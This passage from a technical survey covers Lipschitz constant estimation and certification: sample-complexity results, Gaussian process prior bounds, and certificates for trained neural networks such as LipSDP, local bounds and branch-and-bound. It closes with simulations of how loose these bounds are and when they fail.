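Weng and colleagues answered in a follow-up paper by replacing the rounding step's gradient with that of a smooth approximation. This gives a meaningful score when the evaluator knows which part of the network hides the gradient, but the estimate is still not a bound. The problem also affects functions that CLEVER's theory covers. A staircase lies outside the theory because it has no finite Lipschitz constant, but smoothing each step over a tiny width gives it one and still leaves nearly all sampled gradients at zero. Certificates computed from a network's weights avoid the problem because they do not rely on sampling.

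### How many samples are enough

Some results hold for finite samples. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, prove one for the largest slope among n uniformly drawn inputs without noise. They assume that f is twice continuously differentiable and that the region spanned by the data contains a point as steep as any outside it. For any small enough tolerance t,

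L̂ ≥ (1 − t) L(f) − C₀t

with probability at least 1 − 3 exp(−nκt^(2d−1)).

The proof uses a point x* where the gradient is longest. L̂ is close to L(f) if one sample lies just uphill of x* and another just downhill, each inside a narrow cone around the gradient's direction. The cones' length and opening angle are both proportional to t. The length contributes a factor of t^d to each cone's volume and the angle contributes t^(d−1), which gives the exponent 2d − 1.

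A failure probability of 0.01 requires n to be at least 5.7/(κt^(2d−1)). The theorem gives no value for κ, which depends on the number of inputs, or for C₀, which depends on how strongly f curves near x*. A user who doesn't know f therefore cannot calculate n.

The theorem is pessimistic for smooth functions, because it allows f to curve along the gradient at x*. At an interior point where the gradient is longest, a smooth function has no such curvature. The counting argument used for β then suggests that n needs to grow only like t^(−(3d−1)/4). For t = 0.1, and leaving out the unknown constants, the two counts are:

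| Number of inputs | Samples, by the theorem | Samples, smooth function with an interior steepest point |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 18 |
| 5 | 10⁹ | 3,200 |
| 10 | 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁷ |

The smaller count still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. An engineer who can choose the tests and measure with little noise needs fewer of them if they are run in clusters of d + 1 nearby points, because each cluster measures the whole gradient at one place. By the same argument, about 100,000 clusters, or 1.1 million tests, would be enough for ten inputs.

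*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) turns the largest slope into an upper bound that holds after finitely many samples. The method fixes a grid of candidate constants in advance and takes the smallest candidate that is at least as large as every observed slope. Once a slope exceeds the largest candidate below L(f), the estimate moves to the next candidate, which is at least L(f), and stays there. For x − x³/3 with neighbouring candidates 0.9 and 1.08, about 27 percent of random pairs have a slope above 0.9, so 30 evaluations, used as 15 separate pairs, give a valid bound with probability 99 percent. But the 27 percent depends on f, so a user who doesn't know f cannot tell whether the estimate is valid yet.

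*On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) proves lower bounds on the number of samples any method needs to estimate the constant, with and without noise. It also gives an algorithm based on least squares regression that achieves the best possible rate both without noise and with Gaussian noise. *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (Huang, 2023) notes that few earlier estimators had convergence guarantees.

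No algorithm can avoid the dependence on dimension, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the gradient of f changes by at most M per unit of distance. In a d-dimensional unit cube, n inputs leave gaps about n^(−1/d) wide, and a bump inside a gap can change the slope by about M·n^(−1/d) without altering any measured value. Detecting every change of 0.1M therefore takes about 10^d samples. This is more than the smaller count in the table because it covers the worst such function, which has a bump in the largest gap.

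Noise increases the number of samples needed. If a method fits a separate plane in each small cell of width h, the fitted slope has a random error of about σₙ/(h√(nh^d)). With M = 1, h = 0.1 and σₙ = 0.1, reducing this error to 0.1 takes about 100 times as many samples as in the noise-free case, for any input dimension d. Such a rate describes how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but it does not give an upper bound on L(f) from the data at hand.

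### An estimator that errs high on simple functions

To design controllers, Chakrabarty and colleagues smooth the slopes between all pairs of points into a continuous density instead of using the largest slope itself. Their estimate is the largest slope at which this density is still above a small threshold. Smoothing spreads some of the density beyond the largest observed slope, so the estimate can exceed L(f).

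The estimate was tested on five functions of one input, including x − x³/3, with 100 or 500 data points and 100 repetitions. It exceeded the true constant in every repetition, by between 0.5 and 15 percent on average. The estimate was larger with a smaller threshold or fewer data points.

These errors are far smaller than those of the prior-based formulas. But the excess comes from the width of the smoothing, and the theorem about the largest slope does not imply that the smoothed estimate exceeds L(f). The evidence that it does comes from the experiment, where every function had one input and 100 points were enough to find the steep parts. If all the samples miss a spike on an otherwise flat function, every slope is zero, and smoothing raises the estimate by only about one bandwidth.

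### Why data alone give no upper bound

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* proves a lower confidence bound, despite its title. The method applies to a simulator that returns noisy outputs and can be run several times at each tested input. For any candidate function, it adds up the distances, in standard errors, between the function's values and the average outputs. The bound is the smallest λ for which some function with Lipschitz constant at most λ has a total below a cutoff. The true function's total is below the cutoff with probability 1 − α, where α is the allowed failure probability. When it is, the bound cannot exceed the true function's Lipschitz constant, L(f). The bound converges to L(f) as the number of tested inputs grows.

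The paper suggests raising α to make an overestimate more likely. This can help, but it isn't guaranteed to, because the theorem only caps the chance of an overestimate at α and gives no minimum. As α approaches 1, the cutoff shrinks and the bound approaches the steepest slope between the average outputs. Any excess over L(f) then comes from noise in those averages, so it is small when the noise is small. Raising α also doesn't correct for a spike between the tested inputs.

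No other method can do better without a further assumption. Suppose a procedure takes n random samples and returns a number U that is at least L(f) with probability 1 − δ, for every Lipschitz function f. For any number K, we can add to a constant function a spike with slope K so narrow that all n samples almost certainly miss it. When they miss it, the procedure receives the same data as it would without the spike. U must be at least K with probability 1 − δ when the spike is present, so it must be at least K with almost the same probability when the spike is absent. This holds for every K, so U must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ for the constant function.

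A limit on how fast the slope can change is enough to rescue the bound. With one input, let |f″| be at most M, and let noise-free measurements lie at most h apart and include both ends of the interval. The observed slope between neighbours is the average of f′ over the gap, and f′ differs from that average by at most Mh/2. Therefore

L(f) ≤ L̂ + Mh/2.

With M = 2 and h = 0.01, the bound is at most 0.01 too high. If the user sets M a hundred times too high, the bound is at most 1 too high, and more measurements reduce the excess. The user has to justify M rather than L(f), which is worthwhile only because a crude value of M is good enough. The gaps between measurements are also harder to keep small when the function has more inputs.

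### What an inflation factor repairs

Prior-based bounds overestimate L(f) because they allow for functions steeper than the true one, whereas the largest sampled slope is too low because the sample covers only some pairs of inputs. Estimating the upper endpoint of the slope distribution extrapolates beyond the largest sampled slope, so the result can be above or below L(f).

A common remedy is to multiply the largest sampled slope by a factor r greater than 1, as in the global optimization methods that follow Strongin. The product is an upper bound on L(f) exactly when some sampled slope is at least L(f)/r. Chakrabarty and colleagues, citing an earlier theorem, reject this approach as provably unreliable even for globally Lipschitz functions.

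For functions that are smooth on the scale of the sampling, though, multiplying the steepest observed slope by a modest factor works well. Suppose we take a draw from the earlier prior, with s = ℓ = 1 on an interval ten length scales long, and measure it without noise at 21 points spaced h = 0.5 apart. Around a peak in the slope, the steepest observed slope is typically between exp(−h²/2) and exp(−h²/8) times the peak, or 88 to 97 percent of it. A factor of 1.5 should therefore be enough for nearly all such draws, whereas Theorem 3.2 gives a bound about 54 times the median constant.

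The prior justifies the factor of 1.5, because a squared exponential GP with ℓ = 1 almost never produces a spike between points 0.5 apart. Without such knowledge, the choice of r is an unstated assumption about smoothness. The factor can correct for samples that came close to the steepest point, but not for samples that missed a steep region.

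## Bounds for trained neural networks

A trained neural network's weights are known, so a program can bound the network's Lipschitz constant with certainty. That bound is enough if the network is itself the classifier or controller, because no unknown function remains. If the network only approximates an unknown system, the system's Lipschitz constant still has to be bounded by one of the earlier methods.

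### Multiplying the layers' norms

A feedforward network alternates linear layers with an activation function. Each linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector. The activation function, commonly relu(v) = max(v, 0), then acts on each unit separately.

Take two inputs a distance h apart. The first weight matrix W₁ stretches their difference to at most ‖W₁‖h, where the spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The added constants cancel. ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so it cannot lengthen the difference. Repeating the argument for all m layers gives

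L(μ) ≤ ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ … ‖Wₘ‖.

The product bound can be loose even for a network that computes the identity, x = relu(x) − relu(−x). This network has two hidden units, with W₁ the column (1, −1) and W₂ the row (1, −1). Both matrices have norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2, although the function's true Lipschitz constant is 1. Ten such blocks in sequence still compute x, but the bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

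The product is too large because it is calculated as if every layer received a difference in the direction that the layer stretches most. For W₂, that direction is (1, −1). W₁ produces a difference in that direction, of length √2, but ReLU then sets one of the two units to zero. W₂ therefore receives a change of length 1 in a single unit, which it does not stretch.

The bound loosens in a similar way at every layer of a large network. Under a common random initialization, a wide square weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.83, but a typical change to the input keeps its length from one ReLU layer to the next. After 50 layers, the product of the spectral norms is about 4 × 10²².

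### Semidefinite certificates

*LipSDP*, a method from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), analyzes all the layers together. For each hidden unit, let Δv be the change in its input between two network inputs, and Δz the change in its output. ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so Δz lies between 0 and Δv, and therefore

Δz (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

LipSDP multiplies each of these inequalities by a nonnegative number and adds the results. It looks for multipliers that make the sum imply ‖Δy‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖, where Δx and Δy are the changes in the network's input and output. The implication holds if a matrix built from the weights, the multipliers and L has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest such L is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem with a constraint on eigenvalues. The method also works for other activation functions whose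 slopes lie between known limits.

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, compare LipSDP's bound with a formal Lipschitz constant, the largest gradient norm over all combinations of active and inactive units, including those that no input produces. For a network with one hidden layer, the bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the formal constant. Known hardness results suggest that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better factor.

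But the formal constant can be far too large, because some combinations of active units never occur. In the two-unit block, the slope would be 2 if both units were active, but that would require x and −x to be positive at once. The inequalities for Δz do not exclude this case, so LipSDP also gives 2 for one block and 1,024 for ten. Wang and colleagues point out that finding the true constant requires the biases as well as the weights, because the biases help determine which units are active together.

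LipSDP-Network, the most precise of several variants in the original LipSDP paper, is not a valid bound. Pauli and colleagues later showed that it can return a number below the true constant. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, ran it on a network trained on bike-sharing data and got 5,895, while the exact constant was 10,802. LipSDP-Neuron, the variant described above with one multiplier per unit, is valid.

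Even a valid method depends on the numerical solver, and the valid variants did not converge on the bike-sharing network. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) therefore checks the matrix condition after each solve and switches to a closed-form solution if the condition fails. Without such a check, the number the solver returns is not certified as a bound, even though the theorem about the optimization problem holds.

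Much of the work since 2019 has tried to make LipSDP faster. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split its large matrix constraint into smaller ones without losing accuracy. Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE method (2024) solves a small problem for each layer in turn, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. Its bounds are somewhat looser because it chooses each layer's multipliers before it reaches the later layers. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

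### Bounds on a small region

ECLipsE-Gen-Local bounds the Lipschitz constant on a ball of inputs instead of the whole space. For each unit in the first layer, it calculates the range of the unit's input over the ball. A ReLU unit has slope 1 if this range is entirely positive and slope 0 if it is entirely negative. These narrower slope limits give tighter constants for the units in the next layer, and so tighter input ranges there too.

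Throughout the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, only the first unit of the two-unit block is active. The local bound is therefore 1, and it stays at 1 through all ten blocks. If the interval extends to both sides of zero, each unit is active for some inputs and inactive for others, and the bound for one block returns to 2.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 128 units. The product of norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient norm at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. As they shrank the ball, the most precise variant's bound fell sharply at a radius of 1/25 and eventually approached the gradient norm, which is a lower bound on the constant. The local bound was then about 13 orders of magnitude smaller than the product of norms. This gap is unusually large, though, because a random network with such a small gradient is almost constant near that point.

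The gain was smaller on a trained network. Xu and Sivaranjani trained a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with three hidden layers of 128 units and a penalty on large gradients. Its product bound was 236. They certified each prediction up to a radius of

(score of the predicted class − next highest score) / (√2 L).

The √2 appears because the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times as much as the whole score vector. If L is a local bound, the certified radius also cannot exceed the radius of the ball on which L holds. Over 20 test images, the average certified radius was 6.14 times larger with local bounds than with the product bound.

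In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) use a related semidefinite program with a test of whether its local bound is exact. The program is intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that computes the same function near the chosen input.

Covering a convex domain with balls and taking the largest local bound gives a global bound, because every point lies in some ball whose bound limits the gradient there. However, the number of small balls needed grows exponentially with the input dimension.

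### Exact computation

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest matrix norm among the linear pieces. A network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, although many usually cannot occur. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that even approximating the constant is hard. The paper's method uses mixed-integer programming and takes exponential time in the worst case.

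*LipBaB* (2021) uses branch-and-bound, which can skip most of the regions, and Splittgerber extends it to other piecewise linear activation functions. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate an upper bound on the constant for the whole domain.
2. Take the region with the largest upper bound and divide it according to the state of one undecided unit.
3. Calculate new upper bounds for the parts. If no undecided units remain in a part, its constant is a single matrix norm and also a lower bound for the whole network.
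4. Discard every region whose upper bound is below the best lower bound so far, and repeat until the two meet.

In the ten-block network, a single split at x = 0 determines the state of all 20 units, and the algorithm returns 1. Stopping it early still gives valid upper and lower bounds.

Splittgerber's running times show that the method quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. It took 37 seconds on a network with two hidden layers of 12 ReLUs, trained on wine-quality data, and about 11 hours on the bike-sharing network, which has 44 hidden ReLUs. On a wine network with two hidden layers of 24 ReLUs, it had not finished after 12 hours.

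The constant is faster to compute on a small domain, because fewer regions intersect it. Another wine network, whose activation function sorts units in pairs, has a global constant of 4.23, which took six minutes to compute. On a cube where every input is between −0.1 and 0.1, the constant is 3.32 and took five seconds. If an engineer needs the bound only on a compact domain, giving the algorithm that domain saves time and makes the bound tighter.

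### Measured gaps

When the exact constant is impractical to compute, we can divide an upper bound by the largest gradient norm found by sampling. The true constant is at least as large as the sampled norm, so the upper bound is at most this ratio times the true constant. We calculated the ratios below from the published values. Wang and colleagues measured distance by the largest change in any pixel and sampled 200,000 inputs. Splittgerber used Euclidean distance and a grid of 5 million points.

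| Trained network | Product of norms / sampled gradient | Semidefinite bound / sampled gradient | Time for semidefinite bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 16 hidden units (Wang and colleagues) | 3.3 | 1.06 | 22 s |
| MNIST, 256 hidden units (Wang and colleagues) | 8.8 | 1.4 | 71 s |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 64 units per hidden layer (Wang and colleagues) | 73,000 | 7.4 | 330 s |
| Wine quality, two hidden layers of 12 units (Splittgerber) | 3.5 | 1.10 | 27 s |

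For shallow networks, semidefinite programming gives fairly tight bounds. On the wine network, the exact constant is 1.74 and LipSDP-Neuron gives 1.84, which is 6 percent higher. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the polynomial optimization method of Latorre and colleagues took much longer than the semidefinite method and gave looser bounds, with ratios of 1.5 and 3.3 on the two shallow MNIST networks. The ratio of 7.4 for the eight-layer network may reflect a loose upper bound, a steep region that the samples missed, or both.

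For much larger networks, the only bound available is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Khromov and Singh (2023) measured how loose it becomes in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, the product exceeded the largest sampled gradient norm by about 40 orders of magnitude. A certified radius computed from such a bound would be effectively zero.

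Khromov and Singh argue that the true Lipschitz constant is much closer to the sampled value than to the product. In a test on a network with two inputs, the largest gradient norm at the training points was 136. Sampling a million points across the whole domain raised it only to 144, while the product was 389. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points were close to those boundaries.

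This is good evidence for two inputs, where a million points leave only small gaps. For ImageNet, Khromov and Singh mixed the 1,000 training images that had the largest gradient norms, and the gradient norms of a smaller network less than doubled. But an ImageNet input has 150,528 coordinates, and mixtures of 1,000 images cover a very small part of that space. The evidence is relevant to the constant near realistic images, which is their main interest, but it does not rule out much steeper slopes on a compact domain that includes other inputs.

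For a vision transformer, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants gives no finite bound. The attention layers multiply functions of the input, so their slopes can grow without limit as the input grows. On a compact domain the Lipschitz constant is finite, but certifying a bound requires tracking the range of values that each layer receives.

### Bounding the share of steep pairs

Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, regard a small constant on the whole input space as too strict a requirement for most trained networks. They adopt a weaker property first proposed in *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019). For a network f and two inputs x and x′ drawn independently from a given distribution, it requires

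P(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − ε.

Setting ε to zero and r to infinity recovers the ordinary Lipschitz condition, provided that the distribution covers the whole domain.

Their algorithm, PROLIP, represents the input distribution with a second network that turns random Gaussian vectors into realistic inputs. It takes a box of Gaussian vectors and bounds the inputs that the box can produce. It then bounds every partial derivative of f on that set, which gives a Lipschitz constant. Finally, it calculates the probability that two random vectors both fall in the box, and at least that share of pairs satisfies the constant. Unlike CLEVER and the other estimates from sampled slopes, this constant is proven to hold for every pair from the box.

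Covering most pairs this way is difficult. A box with 10 percent of the probability contains only 1 percent of the pairs. Mangal and colleagues sketch a search that adds up each box's share of the pairs and stops when the total reaches 1 − ε. If the boxes do not overlap, the total is the sum of their squared probabilities, which is never more than the probability of the largest box. For ε = 0.1, a single box must therefore hold at least 90 percent of the probability. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that this stopping rule is stricter than necessary, because the property concerns only pairs that are close together.

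The property is also much weaker than a bound that holds everywhere, because a function can be very steep where few pairs fall, as with the narrow bump described earlier. This is true even if we consider only close pairs. Suppose a function on [0, 1] is flat except in the middle, where it rises by 1 over a millionth of the interval. Only about 0.5 percent of uniformly drawn pairs within 0.01 of each other lie on opposite sides of the rise.

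But a controller's inputs are not independent random draws. Feedback can hold a system at the rise, where almost every small movement violates the bound, and an attacker or an optimizer may search for such places. The guarantee also does not identify which pairs violate L, so it cannot certify a ball around any particular tested input.

A bound on the fraction of close pairs that violate L still limits how many inputs have many violating neighbours. If one in 10,000 close pairs violates L, then by Markov's inequality at most 1 percent of inputs, weighted by how often they occur in close pairs, can have violations with more than 1 percent of their neighbours. That may be enough for a classifier whose future inputs resemble the assumed distribution.

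### Training for a tight bound

Another approach is to control the bound during training. In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) limit the norm of each layer and move the weights back within those limits during optimization. They report that this works about as well as other ways of preventing overfitting, and that combining it with them improves performance. Limiting the product of the norms makes the bound small, but the bound can still be much larger than the network's true constant.

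For ReLU networks, this gap limits what the network can learn. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but its usual ReLU form, relu(x) + relu(−x), has a product bound of 2. Scaling that network down to a bound of 1 gives |x|/2, which differs from |x| by up to 0.25 on [−1, 1] even after adding the best constant. Splittgerber cites a proof by Huster and colleagues that no ReLU network with a product bound below 2 can learn |x|.

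Sorting units in pairs avoids the problem. If the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts the larger value first, and the second layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2. The result is |x|, and both weight matrices have norm 1, so the product of their norms is also 1. Sorting only rearranges values, so it does not shrink a small change in them, as ReLU does when it switches off a unit.

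The product bound is exact if the weight matrices also preserve length. Suppose every hidden layer has as many units as the input and an orthogonal weight matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. Suppose also that the single output is a weighted sum whose weight vector has length 1. By the chain rule, the gradient is this weight vector multiplied only by matrices that preserve length, so its norm is 1 wherever the gradient exists. The product bound is also 1.

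Changing the activation function without constraining the weights does not reliably tighten the product bound. In Splittgerber's tests on ordinary trained networks, the product was 1.4 times the exact constant with a sorting activation and 3.4 times with ReLU for a small network trained on wine data. But on abalone data, used to predict a shellfish's age, the product was 2.3 times the exact constant with sorting and 1.3 times with ReLU.

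Wang and colleagues warn that training against a loose bound can reduce accuracy significantly, because it forces the network to be smoother than the user intended. A tight bound avoids this loss, but a network with a low Lipschitz constant still cannot fit a function that is steeper than that constant allows. Wang and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Bubeck and Sellke which implies that a network needs many more parameters to be both accurate and smooth.

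Khromov and Singh observe that explicit Lipschitz training has had little practical uptake outside some specialized areas, and suggest that very wide networks may become smoother without it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, both the sampled gradients and the product of norms peaked near the width at which the network could just fit the training data, then fell as the network grew wider. But ordinary training does not guarantee this decrease, so a user who needs a certificate must still compute a bound for the trained network.

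## Simulations of how loose the bounds are and when they fail

The bounds proved from a Gaussian process prior assume that the user knows the kernel and its parameters. In simulations where researchers had to fit or guess the parameters, the bounds were sometimes far too large and sometimes false. Numbers below without a named source are our own calculations.

### A factor of 10 to 100

Lederer and colleagues (2019) measured how loose Theorem 3.2 is for the earlier test function f(x) = 1 − sin x₁ + 1/(1 + exp(−x₂)), whose true constant is about 1.03. They placed 81 measurements on a regular grid over [0, 3] × [−3, 3], with noise variance 0.01, and fitted a squared exponential kernel with a separate length scale for each input. They applied the theorem to the larger rectangle [−6, 4] × [−4, 4] with a failure probability of 0.01. The bound was 10 to 100 times too large.

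The factor depends heavily on the fitted parameters. If the fit had given s = 1 and a length scale of 2 for both inputs, the bound from Theorem 3.2 would be about 90, which is 87 times the true constant. With a length scale of 4, it would be 32, or 31 times the true constant. The function and the proof are the same in both cases, so one function with one set of fitted parameters can't give a general figure for how loose the theorem is.

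The 2021 paper repeats the exercise with 25 measurements, the newer logarithmic formula, and sin(2x₁) in place of sin x₁. Lederer and colleagues again call the resulting constant conservative, but don't say by what factor it is too large.

### Random kernel parameters and no data

The 2021 paper also tests the opposite problem, in which the kernel parameters are wrong and the uniform error bound fails. This bound limits the model's prediction error at every point of the domain at once.

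The first experiment uses no data. The function is sin x₁ + 1/(1 + exp(−x₂)) on the square [−4, 4]², and the allowed failure probability is 0.1. In each of 1,000 runs, Lederer and colleagues drew the signal standard deviation s and the inverse length scale 1/ℓ from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. They compared these draws with a second set that also had to fit the prior knowledge that f reaches 1.5 somewhere, and that its slopes reach 0.8 along x₁ and 0.2 along x₂, each with probability 0.99. For this second set, they redrew any parameters for which the formulas for the largest value and slope ruled this out.

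The paper plots the share of the square on which the error bound fails and reports that the limits "significantly reduce" this share. We can roughly calculate what happens from the paper's settings. Without data, the model predicts zero everywhere with standard deviation s, and the error bound is about 5.5s. Since f reaches 1.98, the bound holds on the whole square only if s is at least 0.36. Without the limits, fewer than one draw of s in 1,000 is that large.

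| Kernel parameters | Runs in which the bound fails somewhere | Share of the square where it fails, typical run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | more than 99.9% | about 80% |
| Random, with limits from prior knowledge | about 98% | about 35% |

The limits therefore help, but their reliability is far below the promised 90 percent. Lederer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed extremes were smaller than the real ones.

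The limits are also weak because the slope formula behind them is loose enough to accept priors that are far too smooth. Here it accepts a prior with s/ℓ of about 0.02.

The same random parameters also make the Lipschitz bound false, putting it below the true constant for about 96 percent of the unrestricted draws. For a median draw, with s = 0.035 and ℓ = 29, Theorem 3.2 gives a bound of 0.08, about one thirteenth of the true constant of 1.03.

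This experiment shows what bad parameters can do, but not how often engineers end up with them. Few people would choose a signal standard deviation of 0.035 for a function whose values range from −1 to 2.

### Data from half of the domain

The second experiment is closer to practice, because the parameters come from data. The function is

f(x) = (1 − tanh(100x₂)) x₁ on [−4, 4]².

For positive x₂, f is almost exactly zero except in a thin strip next to the line x₂ = 0. For negative x₂, it is almost exactly 2x₁. The change between them is so steep that the slope along x₂ reaches 400. Lederer and colleagues placed all 20 training points in the half of the square where x₂ is positive. They fitted a Matérn 3/2 kernel by maximum likelihood, with and without limits based on prior knowledge, and repeated this 1,000 times. This time the prior knowledge was that f reaches 8 and its slope along x₂ reaches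 400, each with probability 0.5.

Nearly all the training outputs are close to zero, so an unrestricted fit tends to stay close to zero everywhere. But in the lower half, |f| reaches 8. The paper plots how often the error bound fails and concludes that the limits make the bound significantly more reliable.

The Lipschitz constant in this experiment comes from Corollary 8, which requires fourth-order derivatives that the Matérn 3/2 kernel lacks. The entropy argument explained earlier works for this kernel anyway, so the missing derivatives are unlikely to explain the failures. The fitted parameters are a much bigger problem. Even with s = ℓ = 1, a much rougher prior than the data suggest, the corollary gives a bound of only about 130 for a function whose true constant is 400.

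### How a long length scale makes the bound false

Every prior-based bound on L(f) is a multiple of s/ℓ, so if the fitted s is half the right value, the bound is half as large as it should be. Overestimating ℓ by a factor of two lowers the bound at least as much, because the domain then also appears to span fewer length scales.

The table shows the effect for the earlier one-input example, with true values s = ℓ = 1, an interval of length 10 and δ = 0.01. The fitted s is correct, but the fitted ℓ is too large. A valid bound has to be at least 3.56, and the median draw has a Lipschitz constant of about 2.1.

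| Fitted length scale / true length scale | Theorem 3.2 | 2021 corollary | Rice's formula |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 112 | 36.7 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 40 | 17.6 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 6.6 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.14 |

The sharp bound fails for roughly three draws in four when the length scale is twice as long as it should be, although its stated failure probability is still 1 percent. The bound in Theorem 3.2 still holds with a tenfold error in the length scale, but not with a twentyfold one.

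*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) explains why such errors are common when data are scarce. Short and long length scales can then fit the measurements about equally well, so the likelihood falls slowly away from its maximum, and the true length scale may be much shorter than the fitted one.

In an extreme case, there are only two measurements, s is fixed at 1, and the two outputs happen to be equal. The likelihood then keeps rising as ℓ grows, because a longer length scale makes equal outputs more probable. Maximum likelihood therefore sends ℓ to infinity, and the claimed Lipschitz constant goes to zero.

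The prior-based Lipschitz bound still holds when the assumed length scale is too short. With a stationary kernel, a draw with length scale 2 has the same distribution as a draw with length scale 1 stretched to twice its width. Stretching halves every slope, and the same interval then contains only half as much of the original function. The steepest slope therefore tends to be smaller, so a bound calculated for ℓ = 1 also covers the stretched function. The same argument works on any convex domain when all the length scales change by the same factor.

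### Error bounds under a wrong kernel

To test misspecification, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 random functions on [−1, 1] with a known RKHS norm. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 50 measurements, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and checked whether their error bound contained the whole function.

When the kernel was right, the bound never failed. It also never failed when the functions had length scale 0.5 and the model used 0.2. The reverse error caused trouble. With functions of length scale 0.2 and a model that used 0.5, some functions broke the bound more often than the stated δ allowed:

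| Stated failure probability δ | Functions that exceeded it, out of 50 |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 13 |

The bound widens only slightly as δ shrinks, from about 3.9 to 4.6 posterior standard deviations. This extra width is enough if the kernel is right, but it does little to compensate for a wrong kernel, so a user who chooses a smaller δ is more likely to get a false guarantee.

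Fiedler and colleagues found excess failures only when they built the test functions from an orthonormal basis of the RKHS, not when they built them as sums of kernel bumps. Tests that use only sums of kernel bumps, such as the 200 artificial functions of Tokmak and colleagues, may therefore miss failures.

Proposition 4, one of the paper's two theoretical results on misspecification, is not quite right. It states that the error bound holds unchanged if the model's squared exponential kernel has a shorter length scale than the true one. The proof requires that the RKHS norm not grow when the length scale shrinks, which would require the short kernel minus the long kernel to be a valid covariance function. It isn't one, because the difference is zero when x = x′ and negative everywhere else, and a process with zero variance can't have nonzero covariances.

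The norm can grow by a factor of up to (true ℓ / used ℓ)^(d/2), so the user has to increase B by that factor. In the experiment, which has one input (d = 1), the factor is at most 1.6, and the bound was loose enough to hold without this increase. With ten inputs (d = 10) and the same two length scales, the factor could reach 98.

Fiedler and colleagues' Theorem 5 covers any wrong kernel that differs from the true one by at most a known amount ε̃. With this theorem, every function stayed within the bounds in every repetition, but the average width was about 95. A function with norm 2, like the one the paper plots, can't exceed 2 in absolute value, so an interval of width 4 would contain it without any data. They describe this as "some conservatism", which is an understatement. The theorem also increases the assumed noise variance by Nε̃, so the allowance for a wrong kernel grows with the number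 of measurements N.

### Error bounds for unknown length scales

Capone and colleagues let the data determine a range of length scales instead of a single value. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a prior distribution for the length scales and update it with the data.
2. Find a lower and an upper limit for each length scale, so that the true values lie between them with probability 1 − δ.
3. Calculate the posterior standard deviation with the lower limits, which make it large away from the data.
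4. Multiply it by a factor large enough to cover every combination of length scales within the limits.

If the error bound for known length scales fails with probability ρ, the new bound holds with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ). The user has to supply the prior for the length scales, but doesn't have to guess the limits in advance.

The multiplier in the last step is

γ (√β + 2‖y‖/σₙ), with γ = √(product of upper limit / lower limit over all inputs).

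Here √β is the largest multiplier needed for any known length scales within the limits, and ‖y‖ is the norm of the measured outputs. With one input, limits of 0.5 and 2, and 100 outputs of size about 1 with noise 0.1, γ is 2 and the second term in the brackets is 200, so the error bound is more than 400 posterior standard deviations on each side. With 21 inputs and limits a factor of two apart, γ alone is about 1,450. The paper allows a smaller second term if the user checks that the predictions barely change within the limits.

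Capone and colleagues consider the theoretical factor too large for practical use, so they set β to 2 for all methods in their tests. They kept the more cautious standard deviation from step 3. The table gives the share of test points outside the resulting bounds:

| Data set and training points | Range of length scales | Single fitted values | Average over length scales |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
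| Boston house prices, 450 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Mauna Loa CO₂, 50 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Wine quality, 200 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
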